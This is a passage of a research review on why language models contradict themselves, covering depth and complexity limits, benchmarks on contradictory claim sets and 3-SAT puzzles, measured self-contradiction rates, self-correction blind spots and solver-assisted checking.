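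Self-training can remove this limit. The model solves problems twice as long as those it trained on, then trains on its own solutions and repeats the process. Huang and colleagues prove that the number of rounds needed to reach the maximum length grows only with the logarithm of that length. In their experiments with five cups, the length of the problems the model could solve grew in the same steady way.

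Ito and colleagues trained a very small looped model from random weights to evaluate nested claims about a fully described situation. The training claims had one or two levels of nesting. The model learned the task in nine of ten runs, and in those runs it made no errors on claims with 3 to 30 levels, some over 7,000 tokens long.

Much of the model's success came from its design, which has bracket counting built in and prevents attention from reaching outside the expression under evaluation. Ordinary looped transformers trained on the same examples scored 50% to 61% at three levels, where guessing gives 50%. The limits on fixed-depth models don't apply to a looped model.

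### Contradictory directions on a map

Other researchers have tested large pretrained models on sets of claims known to be consistent or contradictory. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, described 20 objects on an imaginary map by giving the steps between them, such as "5 units east and 2 units north". Nineteen steps are enough to fix every position. The contradictory version had 20 steps that could not all be true. The researchers asked the model for the relative position of two objects and told it to answer "INCONSISTENT" if it found a contradiction.

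Each model answered 380 such prompts. The table also shows how often the models got east and west wrong on consistent maps described in the same way.

| Model | Contradictory prompts flagged | East–west errors on consistent maps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.47% | 76.19% |
| DeepSeek-V2-16B | 12.37% | 82.98% |
| GPT-4o | 15.00% | 72.73% |
| Qwen2-7B | 21.84% | 73.60% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 31.05% | 79.79% |
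| DeepSeek-V3 | 38.16% | 81.28% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 41.32% | 55.14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.42% | 26.70% |
| o1-mini | 91.32% | 6.32% |
| o4-mini | 98.95% | 0.00% |

This check is easy in theory. Steps that form a closed loop are consistent exactly when their eastward and northward distances each add up to zero, counting westward and southward distances as negative. Adding many numbers is in TC0, so a suitable transformer could do it in one pass. The prompt also asked every model for a step-by-step analysis. The low scores therefore don't come from a limit on depth. We can't tell from this test whether accuracy drops as claim sets grow, because all the maps were the same size.

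The models that reason at length did best, but they also differ from the others in size, training data and training method. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 give the closest comparison, because DeepSeek built both from the same base model. R1 flagged 20 percentage points more of the contradictions than V3, but this difference could come from what it learned in its extra training rather than from its longer reasoning.

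Many models couldn't work out directions on consistent maps either, and a model that misreads the steps is unlikely to notice that they are inconsistent. Guessing between east and west would be wrong half the time, but six of the ten models were wrong more than 70% of the time, which suggests that they systematically reversed directions. Lin and colleagues found answers in which a model analysed the two objects in the opposite order and didn't flip the direction at the end.

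Lin and colleagues also don't report how often the models raised false alarms, and a model that answered "INCONSISTENT" to everything would have scored 100%. Twenty objects form exactly 380 ordered pairs, so the prompts may have asked about every pair on a single map. If so, the results would be weak evidence of how the models do on other maps.

### A contradiction two steps away

Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, tested 16 models that can run on a single graphics card. In one task, the prompt contained a fact and a chain of if-then rules, and the models had to answer whether the last statement in the chain was true. Most models were nearly perfect even with 128 rules. In another, the chain had five rules, and the prompt also included the negation of the second rule's conclusion. The models had to answer "True", "False" or "Indeterminate", and only "Indeterminate"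 counted as correct.

Six of the seven models trained to give short, direct answers never chose it, and the other chose it 0.3% of the time. The nine reasoning models chose it between 7.5% and 72.5% of the time. The position of the denial greatly affected some of these models' results. R1-Distill-Llama-8B got 90% right when the denial came last and 55% when it came first, while two larger reasoning models did better when it came first.

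Theory predicts the opposite, that detecting the contradiction is easier than following a chain of any length. The contradiction always involves the starting fact, two rules and the denial. Because the number of claims is fixed at four, the check is in AC0, the easiest class in the ranking. Following a chain of any length requires finding a path in a directed graph, which is NL-complete when the links can come in any order.

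However, the comparison between the two tasks is unfair. The correct answer in the chain task was always "True", so a model that always answered "True" would score 100% there and zero on the contradictions. The prompt also didn't define "Indeterminate" as covering conflicting rules. Even "True" is defensible for the contradictions, because in classical logic contradictory claims imply every statement. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't show whether a model noticed the contradiction.

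### Random claims with three alternatives

Tests with random formulas avoid this ambiguity because the model has to say whether all the claims can be true together. In 3-SAT, each claim offers three alternatives, and the problem is NP-complete. Random sets with few claims per fact are nearly always consistent, and sets with many are nearly always contradictory. The switch happens at about 4.27 claims per fact, and ordinary search programs take longest near that ratio. *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (2026) proves that large random sets with 4.268 claims per fact are almost always contradictory, but nobody has proved that the switch settles at one fixed ratio.

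Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, tested whether language models also struggle near the switch. They turned formulas into puzzles in which the model has to find a menu that pleases everyone or report that none exists. Each person is pleased if the group orders at least one dish they like or leaves out at least one they dislike. Near the switch, accuracy fell to about 10% for GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-R1 was more accurate near the switch than the other four were on the easy puzzles.

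The other models did best when many menus worked, which is when a guess is most likely to succeed. R1's accuracy didn't depend on how many menus worked. Its written reasoning resembled a backtracking search, but R1 sometimes stopped before trying every option or overlooked a claim.

R1 was also nearly perfect on if-then claims that link two facts (2-SAT) and on rules with several premises (Horn-SAT). This matches the ranking, since chains of polynomial length are enough for both but probably not for 3-SAT. However, the puzzles had at most ten dishes, which allow only 1,024 menus. The limits on 3-SAT concern the hardest cases as claim sets grow, so they don't explain errors on puzzles this small.

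Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, tested 12 models on larger sets of claims and found that most rarely report a contradiction. With 75 facts and at least five claims per fact, nearly every set is contradictory, but most models called nearly every set consistent. GPT-5 and o1 did much better. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* found the same bias in Llama 3.3 70B, which called 88.3% of contradictory sets consistent.

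*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) tested seven open models and found that formulas built around cycles of implications were among the hardest. The five if-then claims about Ana and Di in the earlier section contradict each other through a cycle of this kind.

To correct for the bias, Zhang and colleagues made a consistent version of each contradictory set with a small edit, such as changing "Ana comes" to "Ana stays away" in one claim. A model got credit only if it judged both versions correctly, so always answering "consistent" scores zero and random guessing scores 25%. With 25 facts, GPT-5 judged 79% of the pairs correctly, while models without extended reasoning typically scored below 20%. With 50 facts, GPT-5 fell to 35%, but only about a fifth of its runs finished before the time limit. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so current models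 may do considerably better.

GPT-5 remained accurate on 2-SAT with 50 facts, a size at which it failed on the harder claims with three alternatives. This is the best match between these tests and the ranking, but it isn't exact, because those claims also make the text longer. Claude Opus 4 missed nearly all the contradictions even on the larger 2-SAT problems, where theory allows a short chain of thought to find them.

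Theory doesn't require GPT-5's drop on 3-SAT to come so early either. If the token formula for the backtracking transformer described earlier also holds for larger sets, 25 facts take at most about 800 tokens and 50 facts about 6,400. A reasoning model can easily write that many.

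## How often do language models contradict themselves?

Recently measured contradiction rates range from 0.04% of question pairs for one model to 44% of question sets for another. Much of this spread comes from differences in method. Researchers look for contradictions within one answer, between repeated answers to the same question, between answers to logically related questions, or between what a model writes and how it later judges its own text. They also calculate rates over different units, such as question pairs or question sets.

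The contradiction rate depends on whether you count answers, sentences or pairs of sentences. If a model writes 100 answers of 20 sentences each, and ten of the answers each contain exactly one pair of sentences that contradict each other, then 10% of the answers contain a contradiction, but only 1% of the sentences are part of one. Each answer has 190 pairs of sentences, so about 0.05% of the pairs are contradictory.

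### Contradictions inside one answer

In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. Another model, o4-mini, then searched each story for consistency errors. In one story, a patient is Michael Johnson in the hospital's records and Robert Wilson on his identity card.

| Model | Average words per story | Errors per story | Errors per 10,000 words |
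|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 9,050 | 0.09 | 0.113 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.16 | 0.305 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.37 | 0.520 |
| Grok 4 | 2,765 | 0.19 | 0.670 |
| GPT-4o | 1,241 | 0.09 | 0.711 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o made the same number of errors per story, but GPT-4o made about six times as many per word, because its stories were much shorter than the prompts asked for. Of these five models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the most errors per story and the third most per word.

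Dividing the number of errors by length is fair only if errors grow in proportion to length. Li and colleagues found that they roughly do. But *ConWriter* (2026), which uses the same measure, reports that some models make fewer errors per word in stories four times as long.

The error counts include some things that aren't logical contradictions, such as abandoned plot lines and sudden changes of tone. The checker also compares passages only two at a time, so it would miss contradictions like the earlier one about the ages of Ana, Ben and Cy.

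For shorter answers, *Beyond Correctness* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without a thinking mode on 2,415 questions about images. An answer counted as contradictory if it kept two incompatible claims without resolving the conflict. With thinking, the rate fell from 0.75% to 0.14% of answers for GPT-5.5 and from 1.18% to 0.44% for Claude Opus 4.8, but rose from 27% to 34% for the very small Qwen3.5-0.8B.

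The questions were chosen because they tend to provoke bad answers, so these rates don't show how common contradictions are in ordinary use. The automatic judge was also unreliable, since only about 54% of the contradictions it flagged in a separate, human-labelled set of answers were real. GPT-5.5's 0.14% amounts to three or four answers, so wrong flags could account for all of it.

Wang and colleagues left out any reasoning that a model returned separately from its answer. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) proposes an automatic check for contradictions between reasoning steps. Such a check has to distinguish assertions from temporary assumptions. For example, the backtracking search described earlier first assumes that Ana comes and then that she stays away, but it never asserts both.

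### Repeated answers to the same question

Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) reported some of the first contradiction rates for chatbots in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs*. They had four models write short encyclopedia-style descriptions of 30 subjects. For each sentence, they gave the model the preceding text and asked it to state the same kind of fact again. ChatGPT, for example, wrote that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on 15 August 1955, but gave 1960 when asked to complete "He was born". According to Wikipedia, he was born in 1957.

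For 15.7% of GPT-4's sentences, at least one such second attempt contradicted the original. The rate was 17.7% for ChatGPT, 19.0% for Llama 2 70B and 22.9% for Vicuna-13B. GPT-4's descriptions had 12.5 sentences on average, so about two sentences per description were contradicted. If contradictions occurred independently across sentences, about 88% of its descriptions would contain at least one contradicted sentence.

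These figures measure how often a model has no settled answer, not how often a text contradicts itself, because a reader of the original description would see only one of the two birth dates. In 63% of ChatGPT's contradictory pairs, both sentences were false.

More recent studies ask a model the same question several times. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) asked several models 270 questions about computer security and privacy, ten times each. GPT 5.5 answered 97.0% of them consistently, Gemini 3.1 94.4% and Claude 4.7 92.2%. A model's ten answers to a question counted as consistent if they implied one another well enough on an automatic score, which is a looser standard than having no contradictions.

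Good answers can still contradict each other. When asked whether HTTPS makes a website safe, Claude 4.7 answered in one run that HTTPS guarantees encryption and checks the site's domain, and in another that HTTPS guarantees only encryption. Both answers scored at least 9 for quality.

A model that gives different answers isn't always contradicting itself. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that the question may be ambiguous or the model may have no preference. For example, when some researchers made models choose which country's citizens to save, the choices varied. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o picked it every time.

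To avoid this problem, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions that had either high stakes or an obviously desirable answer. They asked each question 20 times and had Claude Opus 4.8 sort the answers into mutually incompatible positions. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic kept to a single position on 71% to 94% of the questions, depending on the model.

They also report that these models held an average of only 1.06 positions per question. The effective number of positions on a question is e^H, where H = −Σ p_k log p_k and p_k is the share of the 20 answers that take position k. If 19 answers agree and one conflicts with them, the question counts as 1.22 positions. A model with one conflicting answer on 30% of the questions, and none on the rest, would average about 1.06 positions, and would give incompatible answers about 3% of the time if asked a random question from the set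 twice.

Further training on a narrow task can make a model much less consistent. GPT-4.1 gave compatible answers all 20 times it was asked "Who are you? Describe yourself", but a version trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible identities.

### Answers to logically related questions

A model's answers to related questions can reveal an error even when nobody knows the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that predicts a 50% chance of Argentina winning the 2026 World Cup. To be consistent, the model must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives a lower chance, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong.

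They tested this idea on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess better than any human and scores positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Rotating or reflecting a position without pawns should not change its score, but when they did this to 200,000 such positions, the scores differed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. The failure rate therefore differs by a factor of more than 200 between these two thresholds.

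Questions with a yes-or-no answer don't need such a threshold. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, from July 2026, introduces CRTBench, a test with 350 families of five questions each, or 1,750 in total. In one family, the base question gives the rule that rain makes the ground wet, adds that it is raining, and asks whether the ground is wet. The other versions change it in controlled ways:

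- The contrapositive version replaces the rule with "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining."
- The double negation asks whether it is not the case that the ground is not wet.
- The negation flip asks whether the ground is not wet, so the correct answer changes to "no".
- The passive version asks whether the ground is made wet.

Some families use other rewordings, such as swapping "not all" for "some are not". Models had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Cannot be determined", and a family counts as consistent only if the model answers all five questions correctly. Each of the table's last two columns shows how often a model got both the base question and that column's version right.

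| Model | Base questions correct | Consistent families | Contrapositive | Double negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% | 72.4% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 85.4% | 94.5% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% | 93.8% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 86.6% | 93.4% | 95.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% | 92.8% | 93.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% | 95.9% | 96.0% |
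| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% | 98.6% | 98.0% |

If GPT-5.4-mini had answered each version correctly 98.9% of the time, with independent errors, it would have got about 94.6% (0.989^5) of the families fully right, or 331 families. It actually got 211 fully right. The percentages imply at most 163 wrong answers among the 1,400 reworded questions. About four fifths of the failures involved contrapositives or double negations, although these two forms make up less than half of the rewordings.

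GPT-5.4-mini looks much better when scored on single questions than on families. It answered at least 90% of the 1,750 questions correctly but failed on about 40% of the families.

A family counts as consistent only if all five answers are correct. Five wrong answers that were compatible with each other would therefore count as inconsistent, even though the model would not have contradicted itself. This makes little difference for GPT-5.4-mini, which got only four base questions wrong. So in at least 135 of its 139 failed families, it answered the base question correctly and another version incorrectly.

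More reasoning effort raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 60.3% to 85.4% of families, mostly by fixing errors on the contrapositives. Asking it to think step by step without raising the effort setting gave 61.7%, a difference well within the margin of error of about five percentage points.

GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6% with more effort because its gains and losses cancelled out. It improved from 50% to 94% on families with nested negations and from 84% to 98% on common fallacies about if-then statements, but fell from 92% to 20% on families about "all" and "some". At high effort, it answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions in these families, and the benchmark marked all of those answers wrong. Without these families, more effort would have raised its score from 85.7% to 97.7%.

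In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used a simpler change, swapping the two things being compared. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", whose correct answers had to be opposite. In one pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash usually denied that the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro in Argentina, reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere. But it also usually denied that the Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, arguing that the comparison was meaningless for places so far apart.

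They asked each question ten times and counted a pair only if it met three conditions:

1. The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
2. Across all questions of the same type, the model favoured yes or no by at least five points.
3. The question with lower accuracy was the one whose correct answer went against this bias.

The rate was 13.49% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget. This method finds systematic contradictions but misses many occasional ones. Suppose a model always gets one question right and its reverse right 60% of the time. Someone who asked both would get contradictory answers 40% of the time, but the pair would not count because the accuracies differ by only 40 points.

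On the same test, Gemini 1.5 Pro contradicted itself in this way on 6.54% of pairs, and the newer Gemini 2.5 Pro on only 0.14%. But newer models don't always do better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking had a rate of 1.84%, while the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 had 0.45% with similar accuracy. Raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking budget from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens also slightly increased its rate, because it invented reasons to answer yes or no to some questions it had previously declined for lack of information.

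Lin and colleagues, who ran the map test in the previous section, also looked for contradictions among more than two answers. They gave models sets of 20 items with dates and asked which item in each pair came first. They then estimated how many comparisons one would have to reverse to remove every ring of "older than" claims. This was about 1% of comparisons between recent items for both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, but 13.7% and 9.5%, respectively, for ancient items. These figures are upper limits, because finding the smallest number of reversals is NP-complete. A single mistake can cause many contradictions. If a model reverses only the earliest and latest of the 20 items, that one comparison forms a ring with each of the 18 items in between.

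*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) tests whether a model's answers to related questions are consistent with one another. Each set has about five questions on one case, such as a schedule or a list of access rules. For each question, the model classifies a statement as following from the case, conflicting with it or undetermined. A program translates the answers into logic, and a solver checks whether they can all be true together with the facts of the case.

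DeepSeek-R1 answered 80% of the questions correctly, but only 56% of its sets were consistent. Unlike in CRTBench, a set can be consistent even if some of its answers are wrong. If the model's errors were independent, it would have answered only about a third of the sets fully correctly, so many of its wrong answers must have been compatible with the rest of the set. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, the share of consistent sets rose only to 60%. When the solver checked each answer and the model revised the ones that caused conflicts, the share rose to 94%, though the same kind of solver check also determined the score.

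Not all of the other 44% of sets contain answers that contradict one another, because a single answer that conflicts with the facts of the case makes a set inconsistent. Salla and colleagues give a second baseline for DeepSeek-R1, with 68% of answers correct and 62% of sets consistent, so the exact figures are uncertain.

### What a model writes and how it judges it

Some systems rely on a model to review its own work. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (June 2026) tested whether ten models apply the same standard when they write something and when they judge it. In one test, a model writes an example of a concept, such as the sunk cost fallacy. The same model then judges, in a new prompt, whether the text is a valid example. The study has 3,951 cases from 12 such tests, covering 491 concepts.

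A model that judged at random would agree with itself half the time on a yes-or-no test but only a fifth of the time when choosing among five options. To make the tests comparable, Mancoridis and Hitzig correct for chance:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Random judgments score 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. An observed agreement of 60% scores 0.2 on a yes-or-no test and 0.5 on a test with five options.

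Across the ten models, agreement was 94% for single examples of a concept (0.89 after correction for chance) and 80% for lists of examples (0.60). Agreement was lowest, at 46% (−0.08, slightly worse than chance), on a test in which the model had to give a correct answer with deliberately incomplete reasoning and then judge whether the reasoning was incomplete. When 200 cases from all the tests were repeated five times each, the results matched the most common outcome 92% of the time, so random variation explains little of the disagreement.

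A model can disagree with itself without changing its standard. If it is asked to write incomplete reasoning but writes complete reasoning, and then correctly judges that reasoning to be complete, the case counts as inconsistent.

The correction also doesn't account for a model's tendency to say yes. In all ten yes-or-no tests, "yes" is the answer that counts as agreement, even when the question is whether something is an invalid example. A model that always answered "yes" would therefore get a perfect score without judging anything. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that more work is needed to separate this tendency from real consistency.

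They also compared these scores with how often the models repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. Models that agreed with themselves more often made more of these mistakes, even after accounting for their scores on a standard medical test. But within a single model, greater consistency on a medical concept did not predict more mistakes about it.

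## Do complexity limits explain the contradictions seen in practice?

Complexity limits do not explain most of the contradictions seen in practice. Most of the contradictions that researchers have measured involve two to four claims, and a shallow circuit can check groups that small. Models do make more mistakes when they have to link many claims in one pass, as a depth limit would predict, but they start to fail after far fewer links than their layers allow.

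### How many claims do the measured contradictions involve?

The table sorts tests from the last two sections by the size of the minimal contradictory set, which is a group of claims that cannot all be true but becomes consistent if any one claim is removed.

| Test | Source | Claims in a minimal contradictory set | Could one pass check them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with X and Y swapped | Arcuschin and colleagues | 2 | Yes |
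| Rewordings of one question | *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* | 2 | Yes |
| Planted conflicts among 24 to 32 claims | He and colleagues | 2 | Yes |
| Which of two items came first, for 20 items | Lin and colleagues | 2 or 3 | Yes |
| If-then rules with one denial | Islam and colleagues | 4 | Yes |
| Steps on a map of 20 objects | Lin and colleagues | Up to 20 | Yes, by adding |
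| Random claims with three alternatives | Hazra and colleagues | Grows with the number of facts | Not at every length, unless TC0 = NP |

Models answered the swapped and reworded questions in separate prompts, so no pass could compare the answers.

A ring of "older than" claims can be any size, but Lin and colleagues asked about every pair of items, so any larger ring comes with a ring of three. Suppose a model's answers put A before B, B before C, C before D and D before A. The model has also compared A with C. If it put A first, then A, C and D form a ring of three. If it put C first, then A, B and C do. In a larger ring, repeating this step gives smaller and smaller rings until one has three items.

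Small contradictions can still be hard to report reliably in a long text. Song and colleagues point out that a checker that compares claims in pairs raises more false alarms as the number of claims grows. If the checker had an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each compatible pair, it would report a contradiction in about 99% of consistent texts with thirty claims.

### Where models run out of steps

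Some results look like the effect of a depth limit even though the task is within that limit. Lin and colleagues described the same kind of map in three ways. GPT-4o made no east–west errors when the prompt gave coordinates for all 20 objects. Its error rate was 4.7% when the prompt gave each object's position relative to one central object, and 72.7% when it gave each position relative to the previous object, so that the model had to add up a chain of steps. DeepSeek-R1 made no errors in the first two versions and had an error rate of 26.7% in the third. A suitable model could do all three versions in one pass, because addition is in TC0.

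*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) compares short direct answers with written reasoning on mathematics problems. With direct answers, the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-32B fell from 45.5% on problems with one equation to 15.4% on problems with seven or more. With written reasoning, it stayed between 82% and 89%. Problems with more equations may be harder in other ways too, and written reasoning adds computation as well as sequential steps. Kurtulush acknowledges that the experiment can't separate the effects of added computation and sequential steps. The paper also classes these problems as P-complete, but that term applies to problems whose size can grow without limit, and the easier of the paper's two sets of mathematics problems needs only two to eight steps.

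*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) reports a cleaner test. The prompt lists the links of several equally long chains that start at the same point, and it names the far end of one chain. The model has to name that chain's first link. Nothing near the start identifies the right chain, so the model has to trace it. Without written steps, a small transformer trained from scratch did better than chance on chains of up to three steps. GPT-4o managed five after extra training on the task, and GPT-5.4 managed seven with a few worked examples in the prompt. Models that learned to write down the steps handled 20, the most tested.

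The small transformer had enough layers. Adding more didn't help, and earlier research had taught small transformers to trace at least 15 steps in one pass by mixing short and long chains in training. Xu and colleagues also found that models trained only on six-, seven- or eight-step chains never did better than guessing, while models trained on five-step chains could then trace up to eight. The architecture could represent a method for longer chains, but training on long chains alone didn't produce it. This matches the globality barrier described earlier.

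Models show a similar limit on questions that combine facts from memory. One question in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* asks which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death. Without writing out steps, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of such two-step questions and 34% of three-step ones. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that even transformers with 8 billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, scored only about 50% on two-step questions about birth years, although every model scored at least 99.1% on the single steps. Two lookups need only a few layers, so this limit also comes from training.

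*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* provides the best evidence that architecture matters. It describes Astra as a looped transformer and estimates that it can combine four or five steps without writing anything, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one question, the model has to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. Astra was right every time and Sol 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade only as the last national capital down the Danube, Astra's score fell to 70% and Sol's to 0%. When it also described the Danube only as the longest river through Einstein's birth city, Astra scored 20% and Sol 0%.

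Astra may not be much deeper than other models. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. The post suggests that looping helps because it gives the model several chances to retrieve facts stored in early layers, but comparing Astra with Sol doesn't prove this because the two models also differ in other ways.

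If tracing a ring of "older than" claims is about as hard as tracing these chains, GPT-5.4 would probably miss a ring of a dozen claims when it answers immediately. Few of the tests in the table contain contradictions that involve that many claims.

### The finite-size objection

The limits on one pass apply to texts of unlimited length, while a real model has a maximum window and dozens of layers. For any fixed length, some fixed number of layers is enough. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculate how large a problem a transformer of a given depth can handle. With 32 layers, it can track a system such as the five cups through 107 moves and find routes among 128 places. With 80 layers, it can handle about 440,000 moves and 2.1 billion places. At this rate, doubling the number of places takes only two more layers, although route-finding also needs a great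 many filler tokens.

One reply is that some lower bounds do state a size. Kurtulush takes the bound by Chen and colleagues on chains of lookups and works out the shortest text, n* tokens, to which it applies. For a model with L layers, whose heads together output H·d·p bits in each layer, the result is

n* = (H·d·p)^(2^(4L)).

For Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28 layers and H·d·p = 57,344, the theorem first applies at about 10^(10^34.4) tokens. The number of digits in that length is a 35-digit number. The bound is far too loose to predict any mistake that a real model makes, and it is even looser for deeper models because each extra layer multiplies the exponent by 16.

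Another approach counts the sequential steps in a particular model. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) breaks one pass into operations that take at most two inputs and measures the longest chain of them. For Gemma 3 27B, this chain has at most 11,322 + 20·log₂ T operations, where T is the number of tokens. The limit is 11,662 at the maximum context window, so one pass can't do a check that needs 12,000 consecutive operations.

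But the doubling method finds any ring of "older than" claims among a million people in 20 rounds. Each round takes about 21 levels of two-input gates, one to join pairs of claims and 20 to combine the results, so all 20 rounds take about 420 levels. The limit for Gemma is almost 28 times as large. A real model would run out of width before it ran out of depth. No one knows how to prove that an ordinary consistency check needs thousands of consecutive steps.

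The theory is better at predicting trends. When Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers on state-tracking problems, the depth needed grew roughly with the logarithm of the input length, as their theorems predict. Failures on very short inputs need another explanation. For instance, Peng and colleagues describe models failing small function-composition problems, but their theorem applies only to lists with more entries than a layer has parameters.

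### Other causes of contradiction

Models often fail to check their own text even when they could. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, then measured how often the model still reached the right answer. Tsui defines the blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error).

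Across 14 open models without extended reasoning, the average blind spot was 64.5%, meaning that for every 100 errors the models corrected when the user had made them, they corrected only about 35 when the same errors appeared as their own. The number of layers was also the same in both cases, so a depth limit can't explain the gap. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

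These errors were planted, and many were obvious. When Tsui took errors that models had made on their own and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Prompting a model to look again may therefore not be enough to catch most natural errors.

Formal proofs give similar evidence. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested models on writing proofs that a program could check and, separately, on judging single inferences. When judging inferences in isolation, models often rejected ones they had used in their own proofs.

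Training data probably contribute to this. Tsui counted words that can introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "However", in data used to train chatbots. In five common datasets for models that answer directly, the typical example contained none. In OpenThoughts3, which reasoning models wrote, the median example contained 170. Further training on just 5,306 examples of corrections cut the blind spot by 76.0%. Training may also reward plausible answers over consistent ones, but this is harder to show. Many models call nearly every set of claims consistent, which fits this idea but could have other causes.

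Random sampling explains some of the contradictions between repeated answers, but few of those between answers to reworded prompts. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* turned off random sampling for every model except o4-mini, which didn't have that option, yet o4-mini was the most consistent. When Mancoridis and Hitzig had models judge their own text, repeated runs usually gave the same result.

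Models also misread logical forms. In the reformulation tests, GPT-5.4 did no better overall with extra reasoning effort because it wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" to questions about "all" and "some". It gave that answer even to 24 of the 50 base questions. A shortage of steps can't explain these errors, since the model made more of them when it had more steps. Lin and colleagues found other misreadings. Many models misjudged which of two negative longitudes, such as −82° and −91°, is further east. In a family tree where no chain had more than five links, most errors involved in-laws or a person's gender.

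Searching a long list for contradictions is a separate difficulty. A study by He and colleagues found that models discarded many good claims along with the planted conflicts, and that asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't fix this. The researchers then wrote a program that uses the model to check whether a set of claims is consistent, splits a contradictory set in half and checks each half. If neither half is contradictory, the conflict spans both, so the program includes one half in each query while it narrows down the other. Finding a conflict of k claims among N takes a number of queries proportional to k log N.

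With this procedure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 95.7% of the claims it should have kept, up from 61.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6 kept 96.8%, up from 57.4%. On a second dataset, where direct judging already worked well, Opus 4.6 did slightly worse with the procedure. The gains on the first dataset show that the models could detect conflicts between two claims that they had failed to isolate in a long list.

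### Can models correct themselves without outside feedback?

Jie Huang and colleagues showed in 2023 that GPT-4 and similar models often did worse on reasoning problems after reviewing their own answers without outside feedback. In 2024, Kaya Stechly, Karthik Valmeekam and Subbarao Kambhampati found that GPT-4's accuracy on puzzles and planning problems also fell when it criticised its own solutions, but rose when a reliable program checked them.

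Nobody had trained those models specifically to correct themselves. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reviews later methods that train models to do so. SCoRe (2024) uses reinforcement learning over several attempts at a problem, while S²R (2025) trains verification and correction as separate abilities. The review concludes that reinforcement learning makes self-correction usable but imitating examples does not. Tsui's result is a partial exception, since imitating a few thousand corrections removed most of the blind spot for planted errors.

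These models can work without outside feedback once deployed, but their training often depends on it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists several such training methods, including PAG, ThinkTwice and PASR, and notes that they often rely on answers a program can verify or on another model's judgement. Consistency in open-ended prose is harder to reward this way, because there may be no reference answer to check against.

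As explained earlier, a model that writes out its review can in theory find contradictions that it can't find when it answers in one word. But neither kind of review helps if the model misreads the same claim twice.

### Translating claims for a solver

A solver is a program that decides whether formulas can all be true together. It can use as many steps as it needs, so the model's depth no longer limits the check itself. Solver feedback improved DeepSeek-R1's consistency far more than written reasoning did (see the previous section).

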